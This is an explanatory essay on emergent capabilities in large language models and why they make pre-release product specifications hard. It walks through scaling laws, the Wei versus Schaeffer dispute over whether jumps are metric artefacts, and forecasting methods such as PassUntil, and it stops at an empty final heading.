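# Unpredictable emergent capabilities and the problem of specifying an AI product before release

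## What a product specification needs and what a trained model provides

A large language model is a program that produces text, code and other output in response to written requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell these models as general-purpose products. The models gain their skills through training on very large amounts of data, and researchers disagree about how well developers can predict what a new model will be able to do. Some skills have appeared in large models but were almost absent from smaller models of the same design. Researchers call these skills emergent, though critics reply that many of these jumps result from how testers score the answers. The disagreement matters because most manufacturers specify what a product does before selling it, and buyers, inspectors and regulators rely on that specification.

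### Specifications for ordinary products

A specification states, before release, what a product does, what it does not do and under what conditions. The maker of a kettle can give its capacity and voltage and warn against running it empty, and an inspector can check the figures. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish a "statement specification", which describes what the thing should do, from a "solution specification", which describes how to verify that it has done it. For a radio, the circuit schematics are the statement specification, and the voltages and currents that an engineer should find at different points in the circuit are the solution specification. With both, an engineer can test a product, trace a fault to one part and replace that part without redesigning the rest.

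Stoica and colleagues concede that most specifications contain some ambiguity, and that describing and testing every possible behaviour of conventional software is notoriously hard. The fair standard for an AI model is therefore a decent manual rather than a perfect one. But the maker of a conventional product has a list of its intended functions before the product exists, because engineers designed the parts to perform them. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of a pocket calculator. It is very capable, but engineers built in its functions one by one, down to the numerical procedures for each kind of arithmetic.

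### How developers make a language model

Nobody draws up such a list for a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that these models learn to do tasks from data instead of from hand-written instructions. The largest part of the work is pretraining, which Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens to autocomplete. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability in similar contexts. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

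The result is a base model, which is built to do little more than continue text. Given an instruction, it may write more instructions instead of following it. Developers therefore train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web search or a filter for harmful requests, and sell the combination.

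Several companies publish a document called a specification that sets out how their model should behave, and developers commonly alternate between further training and testing until the results match what they wanted. The specification records intended conduct, such as which requests the model should refuse or what tone it should take. It is not an inventory of the model's capabilities, which include anything the model can do when suitably prompted or equipped, whether or not anyone has tried it. The pretraining objective doesn't mention translation, chemistry or long division. The model picks these up, to whatever degree it does, because they help in predicting text.

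Researchers have not even settled what form an entry in the inventory should take. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) criticize the field for lacking a rigorous conception of a capability, and they sketch several possible ones. The one closest to a line in a product manual is a statement that a model *f* behaves approximately like some function *g* over a defined set of inputs *A*. An example is "Adds correctly, for whole numbers of up to six digits", which includes both the function and its limits and which a tester could check.

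### Loss, compute and a worked power law

Before training a large model, developers can accurately forecast one quantity, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it, in text it has not seen. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

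Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of models on web text, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion, and plotted the loss against model size, amount of data and training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and it is the usual measure of scale. On logarithmic axes the points fell close to straight lines. A fitted formula of this sort is a scaling law. For compute, provided that data are plentiful and the developer chooses a suitable model size for the budget, theirs was

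L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant fitted to the data. The small exponent means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.00. The formula then gives:

| Training compute | Loss | Probability on the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 6.9% |
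| 100× | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12.0% |

A developer who has trained the models in the first three rows can fill in the fourth row before paying to train that model. According to Bowman, OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4, using small models that together took about 0.1% of the final model's resources.

The straight line cannot continue forever, because text is never perfectly predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten eventually. A common version of the formula therefore adds a floor: L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes and A and α are fitted constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats this as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. The table's numbers are best read as an illustration from 2020, and a developer today would fit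 its own.

Customers, however, buy a model for what it can do, not for its loss. To find out whether a model can do something useful, testers run it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring outputs, called a metric. Under the exact match metric, the model gets credit only if the whole answer is right. A continuous metric, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, changes gradually as the model's probabilities change. Much of the later argument depends on which kind of metric testers choose.

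### Predictable loss, unpredictable capabilities

The gap between loss and usefulness is the subject of the paper that gave this debate its shape. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, most of them then at the AI company Anthropic, argued that large models combine a highly predictable loss with specific capabilities, inputs and outputs that nobody can predict ahead of time. They broke the thesis into four features:

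- Smooth, general capability scaling: loss over a broad range of text falls predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute in the right proportions.
- Abrupt, specific capability scaling: performance on a particular task can rise suddenly, and at a scale that nobody foresaw.
- Open-ended inputs and domains: people can put any request to a model on any subject, so a whole area of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask.
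- Open-ended outputs: even for a given model and a given request, what the model will produce is hard to predict or control.

A model's average performance across tasks can improve smoothly even when its performance on one task jumps abruptly. Any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change fast with almost no effect on the total. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day. None of this explains why a particular skill jumps when it does, and they say openly that nobody knew.

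For open-ended inputs, they cite AI Dungeon, a game whose makers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The makers had accurately described the product they meant to sell, but the one they shipped also kept most of GPT-3's capabilities.

Predictable loss also makes it reasonable for companies to invest very large sums in a training run, because a lower loss tends to go with better performance across many tasks on average. But developers cannot say which tasks will improve, so Bowman describes laboratories as "buying a mystery box". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, still describes total loss as predictable before training, but reports that extrapolation breaks down for individual capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*,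 in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, describes how models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

Critics have disputed abrupt scaling, the sudden jumps in capability between one model size and the next. Even if every capability were proven to grow smoothly, a single finished model of any size would still have open-ended inputs and outputs.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

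*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent capability, which is an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would miss it. On a graph of score against training compute, scores stay near random guessing and then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues add that the point where the rise begins can change, and that better data, for instance, may let it begin with less compute.

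Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found no consensus in the literature on the definition. Krakauer and co-authors would reserve the word for cases where researchers can identify a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. This is a much harder test, and researchers have applied it to few reported abilities. It may well be the better definition for a scientist, but extrapolation matters most to someone writing a specification, and Wei and colleagues' definition includes it.

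However, their definition combines two properties. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) separate them as sharpness, a seemingly instantaneous change from absent to present, and unpredictability, a change at a scale that nobody could foresee. A gain can be gradual but unpredictable, or sharp but predictable, like water freezing at a known temperature.

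Schaeffer and colleagues supply the equivalent for language models. Suppose a task needs an answer ten tokens long and the metric is exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^10. As p climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to about 3% to about 35%, and at 0.98 it passes 80%. That looks like a jump. Yet a developer who knew how p rises with scale could have drawn the whole curve in advance. (Real tokens are not independent, as the paper acknowledges, so the formula is an approximation.)

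*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined snapshots saved during the training of Pythia, a public family of models, and tracked the ability to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. The ability appeared suddenly, but an internal component that attends to the previous token had strengthened a full snapshot earlier in the same training run, so someone watching that component would have had warning. Although the skill is simple and the models are small, the result shows that a sudden gain in ability can be predictable.

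Gains can also be surprising without being sudden. Bowman notes that scores on the 202 tasks in BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tests for language models, follow different patterns as models grow: some rise gradually, some leap, and others stay level, get worse or fluctuate. Anwar and colleagues describe a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. On almost all of the tasks, performance improved again at the largest scale measured, producing a U-shaped curve. Although the curve had no sudden jumps, a forecaster who extended its downward part would have wrongly predicted further decline.

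Unpredictability is a bigger problem for a specification than sharpness. Sharpness mostly makes the problem worse by removing the intermediate models in which a developer might have noticed a capability emerging. A smooth underlying measure helps only if researchers identify it before the capability appears, as Anwar and colleagues insist. A curve found afterward can explain the capability, but it comes too late for a developer who needed a forecast.

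### Before training, before release, after release

A developer can learn what a model does at three times. Before training, all the evidence comes from smaller or earlier models, so any claim about the new one is a forecast. Between training and release, testers can try the model itself on tasks. Developers report these tests in a system card, the closest thing a model has to a specification. After release, users and outside researchers try requests, tools and tricks that the testers never thought of.

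Scaling laws gave OpenAI good grounds to expect a lower loss before it trained GPT-3. But on Bowman's account, the model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt appears to have been discovered only after training. Its ability to do better on hard problems by writing out its reasoning, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, was discovered several months after the public had wide access to the model.

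The dispute over whether capabilities improve suddenly or gradually directly affects only forecasts made before training. If the critics are right and every capability rises smoothly under a well-chosen metric, a developer could fill in more of the specification before paying for training, but the finished model would produce the same outputs and testers would still have to think of the right tasks. If the jumps are real, forecasts would fail more often, but a tester who ran the finished model on the relevant task would still see the capability. The dispute also affects testing indirectly, because a good forecast helps testers choose which tasks to try.

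Forecasts fitted to pretraining runs also account for less of a product's capabilities than they once did, because they leave out later training and extra computation at the time of use. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can substantially change task performance, so models with similar pretraining compute can differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to later training and computation at the time of use.

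Chain-of-thought reasoning is the harder case for either side. When GPT-3 was released, hardly anyone had thought to prompt the model to write out its reasoning, so there was no curve showing how the benefits varied with model size. Researchers later plotted one and argued over its shape.

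## Reports of sudden gains across model sizes

Most of the curves in this dispute come from papers released between 2020 and 2022. Researchers gave the same tests to models of one design at several sizes and plotted the scores. On many tests, scores rose gradually as the models grew. On others, every model below a certain size did about as well as guessing, and the largest did far better.

### Three early examples

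The best-known case is GPT-3's arithmetic. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions of the model and asked each one ordinary written questions, such as "What is 556 plus 497?" They used few-shot prompting, putting solved examples (here 50) in the prompt before the real question, with no further training. Each version attempted the same 2,000 three-digit additions, scored by exact match.

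| Parameters | Score | Correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 3 |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 9 |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 11 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 15 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 18 |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 168 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 1,608 |

Ganguli and colleagues give three-digit addition as the first of their three examples of abrupt scaling. Accuracy was under 1% for any model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Memorization does not explain the gain. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 test problems and found only 17, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating answers rather than recalling them.

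The same eight models behaved differently on word puzzles. Scores for restoring a word whose letters had been rotated rose with each increase in model size, from about 5% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest. No model reached 1% on reading words spelled backwards. A developer who saw only the smaller models' results would have had little reason to expect that addition, rather than reversed words, would soon improve sharply.

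The second example is Gopher, a family of models from the AI company DeepMind. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021) reports their scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. The versions with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 25.7%, 27.3% and 29.5%. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60.0%. DeepMind trained every version on the same number of tokens from the same dataset, so differences in data cannot explain the gain.

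The gain also varied by subject. From the second-largest version to the largest, the score on high school biology rose from 29% to 71%, while the score on high school mathematics stayed at about 23%, slightly worse than guessing. Across all 152 tasks in the paper, Gopher beat the best smaller model by more than a quarter on about half and did no better on about a tenth. Rae and colleagues wrote that scale seemed to "unlock" some abilities, but they doubted that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

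Ganguli and colleagues took their third example from models that Google built to write short computer programs. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin and colleagues (2021) gave each model 80 attempts at every problem and ran the code against three tests. The share of attempts that passed rose from 6% to 13% when model size roughly doubled, from 68 billion to 137 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

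This is the weakest of the three cases. Using the same attempts, Austin and colleagues also measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 80 tries, which rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, to about 60%. A specification should give this steadier measure to customers who can test the code automatically and discard the failures, and the measure that jumped to customers who use the first answer.

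Ganguli and colleagues chose harmless tasks as illustrations, namely sums, exam questions and short programs. They worried that a dangerous capability might likewise be missing from every small model and then appear in a large one, which would make it hard for a developer to assure people in advance that the model is safe.

### The 2022 survey

Wei and colleagues collected such cases, mostly from earlier papers, and presented them in the same format. Each point on their graphs is a separate trained model, with training compute on a logarithmic axis. An emergent ability appears as a flat line followed by a sharp rise. Plotting the number of parameters instead of compute gives similar curves, since most model families increased the two together. Wei and colleagues did not plot the amount of training data, because many developers train every size of model on the same amount of text.

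"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also applies the term "emergent" to prompting and fine-tuning techniques that help only large models and make no difference to small ones or harm them. The leading example is chain-of-thought reasoning. On mathematical word problems, Google's LaMDA models benefited from writing out their reasoning only when training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP.

Their summary table covers a very wide range of scales. A selection:

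| Ability or technique | Model where it first appeared | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after fine-tuning | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher, 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Chain-of-thought on mathematical word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
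| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last entry took nearly 30,000 times as much compute as the first, so there is no single size at which models become capable. The two arithmetic entries also differ widely in model size. Fine-tuning a model to write out its working began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters, about 1/300 the size of the version of GPT-3 that first managed a few three-digit sums from examples alone. The threshold evidently depends on both scale and elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out an ability.

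BIG-Bench is the largest source of reported jumps. Two of the survey's authors sorted all 210 of its tasks by hand according to the shape of the curve. They classed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as smoothly increasing and 45 as flat, meaning that no model did better than chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these categories, for example because they had too few questions. The sorting required judgement about what counts as near-random, but both authors agreed on every task they called emergent. Wei later published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, that goes beyond BIG-Bench.

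Wei and colleagues looked for a pattern in the jumps, which would have been more useful to developers, but found no clear trend to show where to look next. They expected reasoning tasks to be over-represented, but logical and causal reasoning were not, and arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share. The categories with the highest share included analogies, word meanings and understanding emotions. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 emerged only with PaLM, a family of Google models released in 2022, which suggests that a better model could also succeed at some of the tasks then listed as flat.

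### Word in Context

Word in Context, one of the tasks on Wei and colleagues' list, shows how hard it was to interpret a failure. The model reads two sentences that share a word with several meanings and must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set with 32 examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings without success.

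Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was also weak at other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. They thought this might be because GPT-3 lacked two features found in other models of the time. Some of those models were bidirectional, meaning that they used the words on both sides to process each word, and some learned by restoring deliberately damaged text. GPT-3 reads from left to right and learns by predicting the next token. Brown and colleagues proposed building a bidirectional model of the same size.

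Wei and colleagues concluded that further scaling had been enough to raise performance above chance, without the major change of architecture that Brown and colleagues had suggested. Brown and colleagues' diagnosis was sensible, and early evidence supported it. DeepMind's Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, used more training compute than GPT-3 and still did no better than chance with one example in the prompt. Google then scaled PaLM, also a left-to-right model, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the larger version scored above chance.

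*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports results that complicate this account, for a third model almost exactly as large as PaLM. Megatron-Turing scored 48.6% with no examples, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several, so it was close to guessing on the one-example test that PaLM passed. The extra scale is the obvious explanation for the gain within the PaLM family, since both versions trained on 780 billion tokens. But 530 billion parameters were not enough for Megatron-Turing to match that result, and whether it appeared to have the ability at all depended on how many examples the testers supplied.

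A specification has to cover what a product does not do. It was accurate to say that GPT-3 could not do this task under the prompts its developers tried. But anyone who had relied on the architectural explanation to say the same of later left-to-right models would have been wrong within two years.

### What comparisons across sizes can show

Comparisons within one family, with the data held constant, are good evidence that a larger model can do something that its smaller siblings cannot. They are much poorer evidence about how suddenly the ability arrives, because developers train few models near the top of the range. The figures that Wei and colleagues list for each family make the gaps plain:

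| Family | Sizes listed | Two largest models (parameters) | Increase in training compute between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 13 | 69 billion and 137 billion | 5× |
| PaLM | 3 | 62 billion and 540 billion | 9× |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 billion and 175 billion | 14× |
| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 billion and 280 billion | 43× |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 billion and 70 billion | 66× |

Gopher's MMLU score rose from 29.5% to 60% over a 43-fold increase in compute. The score could have jumped at, say, 20 billion parameters or climbed steadily, but there is no intermediate model to test.

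Even the steady climb would have surprised a forecaster. Between 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters, the score rose by 2.2 points, or about 3 points for every tenfold increase in size. Extending that trend to 280 billion parameters gives about 34%, which is 26 points too low. The Gopher result is therefore much stronger evidence that gains are hard to predict, at least by simple extrapolation, than that they are sharp.

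Another weakness is that each point on these graphs usually represents a single training run. A small model may do badly because it is small or because its developers chose poor settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are far more sensitive to these choices than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings they sampled came close to the best achievable loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. With four settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Their models were much smaller than most of those in the 2022 survey, and they measured loss rather than task scores, so the result doesn't disprove any particular jump. But a badly tuned small model can make the step up to a large one look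 bigger than it is. A run with a different random seed may also end with a different score.

The tests were also often coarse. In the addition table above, the six smallest models all score roughly zero, but their counts of correct answers drift upwards from 3 to 18. A test with 100 problems would probably have shown only zero or one correct answer for each of these models. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined closely, a test of logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about three percentage points.

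Models from different families differ in data and design as well as size. On a high school reading comprehension exam, Rae and colleagues reported 71.6% for Gopher and 47.9% for Megatron-Turing, which has nearly twice as many parameters. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance while two larger models, LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion, scored close to chance. That version of PaLM used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from training text with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from splitting numbers into separate digits. Nobody tested these explanations one at a time, because retraining models of that size would have cost too much.

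The 14 tasks show that size alone does not determine the threshold, and later work lowered some thresholds. Fine-tuning models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. Better data or training can give a small model an ability that its developer associates with much larger ones, so a developer writing a specification can't rule out a capability because the model is small.

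One remedy for having few sizes is to study more models. Berti and colleagues describe work by Sun and Wang, who analysed public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and for 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the flat line and sharp rise of the 2022 graphs. The curves were continuous, although several rose and fell in waves. This is evidence against jumps being the normal pattern, but it doesn't rule them out. If each model family jumps at a different size, averaging over hundreds of families will produce a gentle slope.

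### Progress that accuracy did not register

Wei and colleagues suspected that the models might have improved gradually in ways their graphs did not show, so they examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped. Three tasks required a written answer and three were multiple choice. For each model, they computed the cross-entropy loss on the text of the correct answers. This loss can fall even while the model's output is still wrong.

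On all six tasks, the loss fell even where accuracy stayed flat, including among models of up to about 27 billion parameters whose accuracy was close to chance. The small models were therefore improving in a way that accuracy did not measure. A flat loss would have meant that they were making no progress.

Wei and colleagues found that developers could not use the loss to forecast where accuracy would begin to rise. On the three written tasks, the loss curve bent at about the same scale as the accuracy curve, so the bend gave no advance notice. The multiple-choice tasks suggest a reason. A model gets such a question right when it rates the correct option above the wrong ones, but the loss measures only how it rates the correct one. As the LaMDA models grew, the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect options moved together for a long time, and accuracy climbed only once they separated.

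They also rescored three of the written-answer tasks with metrics that give partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the jumps remained. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues challenged that conclusion the following year.

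## Rescoring the same models with smoother metrics

When Wei and colleagues changed the scoring on a few tasks, the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues held the models' answers fixed and still argued that many reported jumps come from the rule researchers use to score those answers.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls as a power of model size:

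loss(N) = (c / N)^a

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would do. By the definition of the loss, the probability of one correct token is then

p(N) = e^(−loss(N))

which also rises smoothly and levels off near 1. For an answer of L tokens, if mistakes on different tokens are independent of each other, the chance of an exact match is

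exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^L = e^(−L × loss(N))

Multiplying the loss by L produces the apparent jump. The score stays negligible while the loss is several times larger than 1/L, and most of the rise comes as the loss falls past that value, which is about 0.1 for a ten-token answer.

A metric that gives partial credit behaves differently. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. It is roughly L × (1 − p), so it falls in proportion as p rises. For L = 10 the figures are:

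| Chance of one correct token (p) | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens | Exact match (p^10) | Chance that a 100-item test shows no correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 82% | under 0.1% |

The last column shows that apparent jumps may have a second cause, a test with too few items. On a 100-item test, the lowest score above zero is 1%, ten times the true success rate in the first row. A model that gets half of its tokens right would score zero on such a test nine times out of ten. A tester would need about 10,000 items to expect ten correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues add a third cause, the small number of large models.

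The derivation's weak point is its assumption that token errors are independent, which can greatly affect the predicted score. Suppose a model gets every token right on half of the sums in a test and every token wrong on the rest. Its chance of a correct token is 0.5, as in the first row, but its exact match score is 50% instead of 0.1%.

Early errors can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a simple task in which each step required looking up a number in a supplied list and adding it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by the fifteenth step, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier steps, accuracy on later steps fell further,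 although this did not happen with models that reason in writing before they answer.

The formula is still a useful guide to long tasks. Sinha and colleagues rearrange it to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake, which is ln(0.5) / ln(p). This gives about 34 steps when p is 0.98, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. An improvement too small to notice on a benchmark of short questions can therefore multiply the length of the tasks a customer can give the model.

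### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began by retesting GPT-3's arithmetic. In March 2023 outsiders could query four sizes of the model, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each one to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump, but the same answers improved gradually with model size when scored by token edit distance.

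They then kept exact match as the metric and generated more test problems. Every size of GPT-3 now scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Exact match scores also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the larger test made the small models' progress visible without a change of metric. But four models, with a 26-fold gap in parameters between the two largest, cannot show how smooth the improvement is. Edit distance is also a crude measure of how close an answer is to the correct sum. For 100 + 278, the answers 377 and 978 are each one digit away from 378, though the first is off by 1 and the second by 600.

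For their second test, a meta-analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results because most other model families were private. They used an "emergence score" devised by the benchmark's creators, which is the range of a family's scores divided by the typical step from one model to the next (strictly, the square root of the median squared step), with a minus sign if performance fell. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 40 give an emergence score of 39, while scores of 1, 14, 27 and 40, which cover the same range in even steps, give 3.

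At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of a jump on this measure. In the list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, the jumps appeared under only four metrics, and exact match and multiple choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple choice grade gives a point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and nothing otherwise.

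The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because if most tasks use them, most jumps would probably appear under them anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, and that the jumps did not appear under the others. They also point out that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few jumps could arise by chance.

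BIG-Bench makes LaMDA's outputs available, so they could also rescore that model. They picked tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, a continuous metric. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gives the correct option, so lower is better. Suppose this probability rises from 0.45 to 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55 across four models. Multiple choice grade jumps from 0 to 1 between the second and third models, while the Brier score falls gradually from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. The jumps on the real tasks also disappeared under the Brier score.

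For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then measured the share of images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, and with some cutoffs this share jumped at a particular network size. They got the same effect from networks that recognise handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

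The image experiments prove that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not that one did so in any particular language model result. According to the paper's limitations section, large language models may well have emergent abilities, and only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

Public accounts were less careful, and made claims that rescoring the arithmetic of four models cannot support. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a university news article, Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". According to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that, because of the 2023 paper, Wei and colleagues' survey had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

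### Measuring very low success rates

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) accepted half of this explanation, that small tests miss the progress of small models, but they rejected the change of metric. They wanted to forecast exact match, and a smooth curve for edit distance does not explain why exact match rises when it does.

Their method, PassUntil, keeps the original metric and gives the model many more attempts. The tester samples an answer, checks it, and repeats until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r / K. With r = 1, a model that first succeeds on its 40,000th attempt scores 0.0025%, where an ordinary test would record zero. The researchers stopped at 100,000 attempts per question.

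Such a sensitive test can pick up lucky guesses as well as skill. One of Hu and colleagues' tasks asks the model to name a film from a row of emojis. They removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model might produce those by accident.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from PassUntil scores. By the exact match formula, the negative logarithm of the score is L × loss(N). This is a power law, so plotting it against model size on logarithmic axes should give a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of data, fitted such lines to the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted one line to the average score on a test and, separately, one line to the scores on each question. For the question-by-question predictions, they also used the loss on questions that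 the small models hardly ever answered correctly.

| Task | Actual score | Forecast from test averages | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Films from emojis, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline result, an error of 0.05%, is the question-by-question forecast in the first row. The forecast in the last row was about 19% too high. All four are still impressive for success rates this low, and a developer worried about a dangerous skill would value a warning at a success rate of 0.3%, long before the model could help an attacker. But the target model was only 1.6 times larger than the largest one used for the fit. To forecast a model ten or a hundred times larger, a developer would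 have to extend the same straight line much further beyond the data.

Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to follow deliberately odd patterns in the prompt. On five, the line bent because improvement sped up as the models grew, and a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. They call this pattern accelerated emergence and say that it remains hard to predict. On the other three, the smallest models produced no correct answers even in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge.

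Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows its own straight line, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits the total, so growth slows. The need to get several steps right (the p^L argument) therefore explains why small models score low on these tasks, but not why growth accelerates.

GPT-3's three-digit addition shows a similar bend. On logarithmic axes, the negative logarithm of the score falls very slowly between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and then about ten times as steeply. Extending the early trend to 175 billion parameters gives a score of about 3%, but GPT-3 scored 80%. The small models' few correct answers may include lucky guesses, which would hide a steadier trend. A forecaster in 2020 could not have separated the guesses from the trend, and would have missed the jump even with the right formula.

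### Objections and replies

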